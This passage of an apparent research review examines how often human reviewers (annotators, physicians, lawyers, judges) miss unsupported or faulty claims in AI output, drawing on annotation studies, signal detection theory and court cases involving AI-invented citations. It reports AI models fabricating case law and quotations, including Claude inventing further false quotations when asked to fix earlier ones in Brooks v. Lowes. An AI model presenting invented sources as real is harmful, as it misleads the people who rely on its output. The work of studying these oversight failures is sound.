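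The models' reasons could have tilted the adjudicators toward "hallucinated", because a model that flagged a summary gave them specific words to check, while a model that passed one did not. The adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in 83% of the QAGS-C disputes and 73% of those in SummEval. The flags may have been right, or a specific objection may persuade people more than a finding of no errors. Atasoy and colleagues accept that the explanations may have influenced the decisions. Showing adjudicators only the article and the summary could have separated the two possibilities.

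The recheck also covers only disputes, so it can't catch a fault that the experts and both models missed. The counts mix contradictions with unsupported claims because the models' instructions defined a hallucination as anything the article did not support.

### Longer sources and unsure annotators

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) gave people much more to read. Four freelancers checked 560 claims from AI answers to questions about the news. For each claim, they had nine or ten articles, roughly 6,000 words in all. One author labeled the same claims with access to the full set of 1,479 articles. The annotators could mark a claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence, among other options, and could tick a box if they were unsure.

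Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how often the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how often they would have disagreed if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator was unsure, and 0.38 for the rest.

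These numbers give only a minimum error rate. About 26% of the claims were not fully supported. Two annotators choosing between two verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 38% of claims, so an alpha of 0.49 means that two annotators actually disagreed on about 20%. When two annotators disagree on a claim that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The average annotator was therefore wrong on at least 10% of the claims, half the disagreement rate.

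Even that minimum assumes that every claim has one right answer. Metropolitansky and Larson examined the disagreements and attributed some to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. When a disagreement does come from a mistake, it could be either a miss or a false alarm. An alpha of 0.38 is a sign of difficult or ambiguous claims, but it can't be converted into a miss rate.

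High agreement can't rule out misses either. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 claims, 20 of them faulty, and each catches 6 of the 20 with no false alarms. If they miss faults independently, they will disagree on about 8 claims and agree on over 99%, although each has missed 70% of the faults. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance would be low, at about 0.3. But if both reviewers catch the same 6 faults and miss the same 14, they agree perfectly by any measure. The RAGTruth annotators may have been closer to the second case.

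Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. They trained 18 fluent English speakers to label each sentence of an AI answer by checking it against a source. The sources averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. The guidelines told annotators not to look up details that the source left out. For example, one answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article quoted him without giving his job, so the correct label was "Not Mentioned".

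After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.46. An annotator can be 77% accurate and still miss many unfaithful sentences, because about two thirds of the finished responses contained none, and an annotator who passed everything would have been right more than half the time.

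Judging by the two accuracy figures, annotators may also make some of the same mistakes. If they erred independently, two who agreed would be right at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of the time. With four labels to choose from, the rate would be higher still, because two people who err would often pick different wrong labels. The actual rate is 89%, a small gap but consistent with the RAGTruth recheck.

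Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the length of the sources, but they call this a conjecture and did not compare annotators' performance on short and long sources. The explanation is plausible because it takes a long time to establish that support is missing. In their labels, 40.0% of responses are unfaithful when the source is under 1,000 characters, compared with 27.8% when it is over 5,000. This could be because annotators missed more faults in long texts or because the mix of questions differed. The mix did vary, and half the responses to one set of paragraph-reasoning questions were unfaithful, compared with 14% for questions about COVID-19.

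Automated checkers scored worse on the longer sources too. But if the human labels for those sources are less reliable, a checker's score would fall even if it judged the claims just as accurately.

Metropolitansky and Larson's results count somewhat against a strong effect of source length. Their annotators had far more to read than those in AmbiFC, an earlier study they use for comparison, but agreed more. AmbiFC's passages had at most 20 sentences, and its alpha (a measure of agreement) was 0.55 for claims that annotators were sure about and 0.21 for the others. The comparison is loose because the studies used different claims. People with long sources may also agree partly because they give up searching at the same point.

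### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area in a simulation close to their ordinary work. Each physician handled 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply for the physician to edit and send, and four of the drafts contained known faults. The physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

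If 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the true miss rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, because the sample is small. Even a 41% miss rate would be a poor result for a safety check.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the fault in, so an edit didn't show that a draft had been properly reviewed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

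The four faults differ in kind, and none is a plain unsupported addition like "she has never smoked":

- **A misspelled drug name.** This is a contradiction if the patient's message or record has the correct name. A reviewer can catch it by comparing the two, or just by knowing the drug.
- **Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.** Current guidance contradicts it, but nothing in the patient's own record need do so. The physician has to know that the guidance has changed.
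- **A possible blood clot.** The draft failed to recognise urgent signs. This is mainly an omission, because the danger lies in the missing advice to get help quickly.
- **A child with diabetic ketoacidosis,** a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The draft treated it as a stomach bug. Medical Economics calls this an omission too, and only five physicians flagged it. The suggestion of a stomach bug is also a claim that the symptoms do not adequately support, so this case comes closest to an unsupported claim.

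The two-thirds figure therefore mostly measures whether physicians notice wrong or missing medical advice. Noticing these errors takes clinical knowledge and attention, whereas catching an unsupported claim like "she has never smoked" takes a search through the record, and a physician could be good at one and bad at the other.

Even a carefully designed test can't give a miss rate without known faults. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had three clinicians rate each of 70 GPT-4 summaries of invented patient records, with the full record at hand. The raters noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in summaries by fellow clinicians. They called only one a hallucination. The summary gave "worsening control" as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication, but according to the record, the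 patient had tolerated the lower dose and had not yet had the repeat blood test.

The invented reason was a good catch because it sounds natural. But nobody knows how many faults the summaries contained, so the 11 found could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. The careful reading also took a long time. Clinicians who wrote summaries of the same records needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read and take in one record, which is over 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice.

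### How far the figures apply to unsupported claims

| Study | Task | Reviewers | Type of error | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, rechecked by Yu and colleagues | Mark faults in AI answers, summaries and business descriptions | Paid annotators, two per response | Unsupported and contradicted | No limit stated; hourly pay | Caught at most 60% of faulty responses and 32% of faulty spans |
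| Atasoy and colleagues | Recheck disputed labels on news summaries | Three experts per summary, then two adjudicators | Unsupported and contradicted, combined | No limit stated | Experts missed about 12% of faulty summaries in QAGS-C and 17–36% in SummEval |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Check claims against nine or ten news articles | Four freelancers and one author | Unsupported and contradicted, combined in the results | Five days for about 520 claims | Alpha 0.68 where nobody was unsure, 0.38 elsewhere; no miss rate |
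| Chen and colleagues | Label sentences in AI answers, often against long sources | 18 trained annotators | Unsupported and contradicted, combined in the results | No limit stated | 77% accuracy alone, 89% where two agreed; no miss rate |
| Biro and colleagues, as reported by PcMED Project | Edit and send AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | Wrong or outdated content, and omissions | No limit stated | Missed two thirds of faulty drafts |

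None of these studies reports how often people catch unsupported claims specifically, but the RAGTruth recheck allows a rough estimate. If Yu and colleagues withdrew none of the original marks, the ratio of 3.1 implies about 1,690 original spans alongside the 3,540 new ones. The estimate treats the 1,988 generalizations and inferences among the new spans as missed unsupported claims. On that basis, the original annotators missed 70% of the unsupported claims if half of the original spans were baseless text, and 54% if all of them were.

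The estimate gives little sign that unsupported claims were harder to find than contradictions. If baseless text makes up more than 56% of the original spans, the estimated miss rate is lower for unsupported claims than for everything else, and Niu and colleagues did find baseless text much more often than conflicts. A source of 381 words doesn't take long to search, which makes this result less surprising. The table has no figure for a clinician searching a 60-page record, which would take much longer.

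Results for software on Chen and colleagues' collection are similarly inconclusive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83.2% of the contradicted responses and 74.1% of those with only unmentioned content. The small RAGTruth detectors showed the opposite pattern, but the difference between Claude's two rates could easily be chance because, judging from the percentages, there were only about 27 responses of the unmentioned kind.

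It's also unclear whether reviewers at work would do better or worse than paid annotators. An annotator knows that the job is to find faults and can focus on it. A doctor who checks a summary between appointments has less time, but may know the patient and notice if the summary wrongly says she doesn't smoke.

Comparing reviewers' hit rates for contradicted and unsupported claims might not need a new experiment. Chen and colleagues had annotators label the two kinds separately and merged them only afterwards, as did Metropolitansky and Larson. Anyone with the individual votes could compare them with the final labels to calculate both rates.

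## Why do reviewers accept claims they could have checked?

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, but a miss can have several causes. A physician might read a draft carefully and see nothing wrong, have a doubt but send the reply anyway, or never compare the draft with anything. More medical knowledge would help only in the first case.

### Ability and willingness

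*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies *signal detection theory*, which comes from the psychology of perception, to people who oversee AI. In this setting, *sensitivity* is how well people can detect errors, and *response bias* is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The errors include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, so the framework is broader than unsupported claims, but it fits them well enough.

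The theory assumes that every claim gives the reviewer some grounds for suspicion. Faulty claims give more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags a claim if the suspicion passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas for a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F:

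d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound claims, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with c = 0 is neutral, and one with a positive c wants more evidence before flagging a claim. In the theory, a positive c is usually called "conservative", which is confusing here because a reviewer who seldom flags claims is lenient toward the AI.

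For a reviewer with d′ = 1.5, rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = 0.75 − c and z(F) = −0.75 − c. At a neutral criterion (c = 0), the hit rate is 77% and the false alarm rate is 23%. At c = 1, these rates fall to 40% and 4%. The table shows the result for 1,000 claims, 20 of them faulty.

| | Neutral (c = 0) | Lenient (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims caught, of 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, of 980 | 222 | 39 |
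| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 773 | 949 |

The reviewers in the two columns are equally good at telling faulty claims from sound ones, but the lenient one misses 12 faults while the other misses 5. Yet the lenient reviewer scores much better on the crude measure of correct verdicts and makes far less work for everyone else, so a manager who tracked only accuracy and speed would probably prefer that reviewer.

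A hit rate alone can't show whether reviewers miss faults because of a low d′ or a high c. If the physicians, whose hit rate was 33%, had a false alarm rate of 2%, their d′ would be 1.6 and their c would be 1.2, meaning that they recognised faults fairly well but rarely acted on them. If their false alarm rate were 20%, their d′ would be only 0.4, and they could hardly tell good drafts from bad. By contrast, the experts who judged the QAGS-C news summaries had a hit rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 and a close to neutral c of 0.2.

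Skipped checks make it harder to tell a reviewer's ability from their leniency. If the neutral reviewer above passes every second claim unread, their hit and false-alarm rates halve to 39% and 11%, which gives d′ = 0.92 and c = 0.75. The reviewer now seems less able as well as more lenient, although their ability hasn't changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise lists poor attention and motivation alongside poor training and badly designed interfaces as things that impair the detection of cues. To tell neglect from inability, a researcher would need to record whether the reviewer opened the source.

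Leniency probably does the most harm with unsupported claims. Even a lenient reviewer will flag a claim after finding a passage that contradicts it, because that is strong evidence. Failing to find support is usually weaker evidence. In the earlier worked example, it left the reviewer only 34% sure that the claim was unsupported. A reviewer who flags only claims that are probably unsupported would let that one through, even though flagging it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

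### When faults are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Searchers who seldom find anything may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or may give up sooner. Reviewers of text could do the same, but the size of the effect may differ because searching a patient's record is unlike searching a picture.

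Some of this leniency is reasonable. For a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the prevalence of faulty claims. If 2% of claims are faulty, d′ is 1.5 and both mistakes cost the same, the best criterion is 2.6, and the reviewer should catch only 3% of the faults. If a miss is 11 times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion is almost exactly 1, which is the lenient reviewer in the table. It takes a ratio of 49 to justify a neutral criterion. A patient with a false allergy entry might well choose 49, but the reviewer sets the criterion, and it is the reviewer who loses ten minutes to a false alarm.

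The formula also implies that making a model ten times as reliable may barely improve the checked output. If the ratio stays at 11 and a fifth of all claims are faulty, the reviewer should catch 92% of the faults, so about 15 faults per 1,000 claims get through. If only 2% of claims are faulty, the hit rate should fall to 40%, and 12 get through. Most of the benefit goes to the reviewer, who raises 39 false alarms instead of about 376. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and their sensitivity may change too, but the example shows why a hit rate measured on test material with many faults may be too high for ordinary work.

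Language models shift their criterion roughly as the theory predicts. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the criterion did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where no condition had such one-sided answers, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only three. These results don't show how far people would shift, and few workplaces tell reviewers the true share of faults.

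Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people also accept bad advice when it is common. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year school students received maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. However, the study tested wrong answers rather than unsupported claims, and a student who couldn't solve the puzzle had little to check the suggestion against.

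### Polish, citations and a good record

Commentators often blame fluent writing. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, writes of a "fluency trap", and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns of false answers in polished, confident language. The explanation is plausible, because readers tend to look twice at clumsy sentences and language models rarely write them. But testing it would require giving people the same faulty claim in smooth and awkward wording, and neither article reports a study that did so.

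Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of citations more directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 people each asked a website ten questions of their own and got short answers from ChatGPT. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, but a random subset of participants instead saw pages found for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

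Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their regression supports this less strongly than it supports the general effect. Having a citation added 0.39 points and having a random one subtracted 0.27, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so estimated trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The regression does show that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

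Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, and the experiment did not record whether anyone opened a page and read it. Trust was lower for the answers people checked, probably because people check what they already doubt rather than because checking lowered their trust. After participants saw an irrelevant address, their trust in the next few answers did not change significantly. The experiment measured trust rather than detection, but it suggests how a claim can get through when the cited source is real but doesn't contain it, since participants rarely looked at even the address, let alone the page.

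A system's earlier performance can also make a reviewer lenient. Reviewers can only judge how common faults are from the ones they notice. If 5% of claims are faulty and a reviewer catches 40% of those, the reviewer knows of faults in only 2% of claims and will think the system is more reliable than it is. Being more lenient then seems reasonable, and the reviewer notices even fewer faults.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, which fit this account. People came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on assistants that supported deliberation. When the assistant later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

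Relying on AI may also weaken reviewers' own detection skills. MIT News reports a month-long MIT Media Lab study in which people who used AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation without it. That would be a loss of sensitivity, which telling reviewers to flag more claims would not restore.

### Accountability and time

The most direct evidence on unsupported claims comes from a study of service work. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, an employee's intentional failure to check AI output. In one experiment, 160 retail workers read a set of customer reviews and an AI-written summary. According to the summary, customers appreciated the colour options, but no review mentioned colour.

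Le and Kunz told some participants that they had to verify the output thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that no manager would look at it. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the false summary by about 1.7.

However, the overall effect was small. Feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on acceptance, only an indirect one through complacency. Felt accountability differed by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale between the two sets of instructions. By the published coefficients, a drop of that size would raise acceptance through complacency from, say, 50% to about 53%. The analysis also relies on how accountable people said they felt, which can vary for reasons other than the instructions.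 Le and Kunz studied whether workers expected to have to answer for their checking, which is narrower than Axios's summary that workers failed to check because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

In another of the six experiments, participants checked four social media posts against a client's brief. Two posts were accurate and two contradicted the brief, one by inventing round-the-clock opening hours and the other by promising free shipping on every order. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the two false posts, but not significantly more likely to accept the accurate ones. A more lenient criterion would normally raise acceptance of both, so this looks more like a loss of sensitivity from careless comparison. But nearly everyone may have accepted the accurate posts anyway, leaving little room for an increase.

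What people are accountable for also seems to matter. A reviewer whose job is to complete a check can do so without finding any errors. When Le and Kunz told participants that their performance depended on following the company's procedure, more complacent participants were more inclined to use a faulty AI-written letter about a warranty claim. When performance depended on the result, complacency was no longer linked to willingness to use the letter.

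Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Wharton School experiment in which people received feedback on each item and cash for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

Le and Kunz also tested workload, using an AI-written refund request that failed to mention a missing charger. Being told about several urgent tasks did not by itself make participants more complacent. Low accountability had a clear effect on complacency only when the workload was heavy and the refund procedure was complicated. But participants only read that they were busy, and a real queue of patients might have a stronger effect. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, because questioning the system takes more effort than it seems to be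 worth.

### Warnings and training

Actual time limits played a part in a Boston University experiment on whether students check ChatGPT's work. According to Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

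Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limits, which imitated real deadlines, had left them less time to check. So the warning seems to have worked where students did not already firmly believe otherwise. This is mildly encouraging for detecting unsupported claims, which requires comparing a summary with its source, but the result is about whether people checked, not whether they found anything. Puppart and Aru gave students a short text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, but it did not reduce how often the students adopted wrong answers.

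Longer training did not make physicians immune to AI errors. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could also consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

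Physicians given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

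Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, which the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A misprint in a textbook or a mistaken colleague would also lower a physician's score without anyone calling it automation bias.

The objection is strong, because the comparison group received good advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, and a third group with no AI would have separated the two. Another group, given the same errors from a supposed human colleague, could have shown whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Following advice that turns out to be wrong also doesn't prove that someone relied on it too much, since a sensible physician with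 an adviser who is right 95% of the time will sometimes make an error by following the advice.

There is some evidence for Qazi and colleagues' interpretation. The physicians had the case descriptions and other resources in front of them, had been trained to doubt AI, and didn't have to use it, so many could probably have caught the errors. But this shows only that they checked too little, which people also do with human advice. Spatola reports that human expertise influenced decisions more strongly than algorithmic expertise in his experiments.

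Other research does suggest that AI advice has an effect of its own. Scientific American describes a study in which people classified images with guidance that was right half the time. Among participants who believed the guidance came from AI, those with positive attitudes toward AI did worse than sceptics. There was no such difference among participants who believed it came from humans. This suggests that automation bias exists in at least some people, but not that it caused the drop in the physicians' scores.

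So the trial is better evidence that wrong AI advice harms trained physicians' diagnoses than that automation bias causes the harm. It also can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it. The right remedy depends on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they defer to it because a machine gave it, a prompt to be sceptical might help. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a measure of that kind. If they would have believed the same error from anyone, they need a quick way to check it.

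## What gets past professional review in courts and clinics?

Lawyers can quickly check what an AI model tells them about case law by looking up the cited decisions in a legal database. US federal courts hold that Rule 11, which makes lawyers answerable for what they sign, requires them at least to read the decisions they rely on. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If reviewers missed faults only when checking was slow or not clearly required, invented cases should almost never reach a judge.

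AI claims that no source supports often reach judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### What Charlotin's database counts

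Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

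Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from such cases, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% false quotations. One filing can contain many errors, and Charlotin lists 18 for *Mata* alone. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives worldwide counts of roughly 1,500 for invented cases, 750 for misdescriptions, and 500 for false quotations, among some 1,800 entries. If those are counts of entries, about five in six involved an invented case.

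Most of the recorded errors are citations to sources that do not exist, and nearly all the rest attribute to a real source something it does not contain. These misdescriptions include both unsupported and contradicted claims, because a real decision may not address the point or may hold the opposite.

Of the American entries, 885 (59%) involve people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involve lawyers. Worldwide, the lawyers' share was 31% in June, based on figures in American Legal Blogger (2026). The lawyers' entries are better evidence on professional review because people without a lawyer may not have a legal database or know that chatbots invent cases.

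Even those entries don't give a miss rate, because each one records a fault that the filer missed and someone else caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number is higher: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases that Charlotin and others can search. A list of 1,000 entries could come from 2,000 filings with invented cases if half of them led to a listed decision, or from 20,000 if only one in twenty did. The list also leaves out invented cases that lawyers found and deleted before filing, which a hit rate for lawyers would have to count.

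The breakdown by type has the same weakness. Records show about twice as many invented sources as misdescribed ones. People could be filing twice as many invented sources, or they could be filing equal numbers of each while readers catch the invented ones twice as often. The second explanation is quite plausible, because an invented source is easier to expose.

### Is the number rising or falling?

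Reports on the trend seem to conflict. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 37 American entries for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports an eightfold increase over twelve months. But Keckley (2026) reported in Law360 in October that cases worldwide had fallen in the second and third quarters of 2026.

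These reports can all be right because they compare different periods. If cases multiplied through 2025 and peaked in early 2026, the 2026 total would soon pass the 2025 total even as quarterly figures fell. The eightfold increase compares two twelve-month periods, so it mostly reflects the surge and would barely be affected by a recent decline.

The list's growth suggests that the rate of new decisions has levelled off. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions on the list on 29 December 2025. From then until 17 May it grew by about 5.3 entries a day, and from 17 May to 10 October by about 5.0. Some additions may be older decisions reported late, so these rates could hide a modest fall in new ones. Late reports also make the latest quarter look low at first.

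There is little sign of a fall among American lawyers. Langham counted 256 entries for them in 2026 by 27 July, or 1.2 a day, and Vaquill AI counted 361 by 12 October, which works out at about 1.4 a day since Langham's count. (The two counts for 2025 are 208 and 207, so the methods seem comparable.)

Recorded cases could fall even if the number of faults did not. Lawyers may be checking more, but judges may also have stopped writing about every instance, or the errors may have become harder to spot. Better models are a less likely explanation for a fall in cases from people without lawyers, many of whom presumably use free chatbots. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates of free and low-cost models are probably not improving on legal questions.

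### A brief that a clerk had already checked

A case in Louisiana shows how false quotations can reach a court after a reviewer has caught some. Paul Wilkins, the lawyer for Herbert Brooks in a suit against the retailer Lowe's, used Anthropic's model Claude to write a brief asking the judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge's account of what followed. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and trusted it to correct them, but Claude invented more, and he filed the new version without reviewing it.

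In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (2026), an order of 7 April from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. describes how he noticed, while deciding a motion, that a brief's citations did not support its claim. The brief said that courts "consistently and uniformly" treat the amounts of earlier settlements and verdicts as irrelevant in a later, unrelated accident case. It cited two decisions, but neither concerned earlier settlements or verdicts. A phrase that the brief quoted from one of them did not appear in that decision, and the page cited was about sanctions. The mismatch made the judge doubt the other citations, and he found six more false quotations.

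| Stage | Who could have caught the errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Law clerk | Found invented quotations |
| Claude's corrected draft | Wilkins | Filed it without review |
| Filed brief | Lowe's lawyers | Opposed the motion; the order credits them with no catch |
| Decision on the motion | Judge | Followed up one mismatch and found seven false quotations |
| After the judge's order | Lowe's lawyers | Reviewed the firm's other filings and alleged a wider habit of misquoting |

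The allegation in the last row comes from Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). One of Brooks's lawyers took responsibility for the errors but urged the court to ignore Lowe's input. On 18 May the judge fined Wilkins $1,000 and, The Straits Times reports, sent him on a three-hour course.

The clerk did the job well, but checked only the version before Claude rewrote the brief. Nobody checked the new text, and the clerk's corrections may even have made it seem safer. The lawyers in *Mata* made a similar mistake when they relied on ChatGPT for copies of the decisions it had invented. Wilkins now plans to have "a human with a law degree" check every citation and quotation just before filing.

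All the decisions in the judge's list were real, so searching for their names would not have revealed a problem. Searching each opinion for the quoted words would have shown that all seven quotations were inaccurate, including two that were close to the original. One had "policy" where the court had written "purpose", and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A reader checking only the gist might well have accepted both, since the changes hardly affect the legal meaning.

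The claim that courts "consistently and uniformly" treat such evidence as irrelevant is much harder to check, because it is about case law in general. The judge established only that the two cited decisions did not support it. He still excluded the amount of Brooks's earlier verdict, as the brief had asked, relying partly on a decision the brief had not cited for that point.

### Who happens to notice

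In *Brooks*, a chance suspicion led the judge to do a full check. A chance suspicion also seems to have prompted the check in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in which a government lawyer filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations and misstated holdings. His opponent was a retired Air Force colonel representing himself. According to *The Cases That Don't Exist* (Cringely, 2026), the colonel thought the brief did not sound like the law it supposedly quoted, and looked it up.

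Cringely argues that the courts depend on whoever happens to notice, and that most of the time nobody checks. The first point fits both cases, but cases in which someone noticed can't establish the second. Still, opposing lawyers are not a dependable safeguard. The Straits Times describes a Mississippi case in which the judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for citing decisions that did not exist.

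Some reviewers have even better grounds for suspicion because they witnessed the events the AI describes. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* summarises a ruling about a document a plaintiff had prepared, which contained invented testimony from depositions (sworn interviews before trial). His lawyer failed to catch the inventions, which the judge found "hard to fathom" because the lawyer had conducted the depositions himself and had the transcripts. He apparently didn't check the document against his memory or the transcripts.

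### Visit notes and the doctor's memory

Doctors who use an *ambient scribe* are in a similar position to that lawyer. The software records a visit and drafts a note, which the doctor then corrects and approves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 doctors who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. Each was supposed to evaluate about 20 drafts, but most evaluated fewer, for a total of 356.

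The physicians reported omissions in 18.0% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion was something from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. A hallucination was information that was inaccurate, undiscussed and made up by the AI. This definition comes closer to describing an unsupported claim than most in the research, but because it includes "inaccurate", a physician could reasonably have left the hallucination box unticked for a claim that was unsupported but true, such as Mrs K.'s "never smoked".

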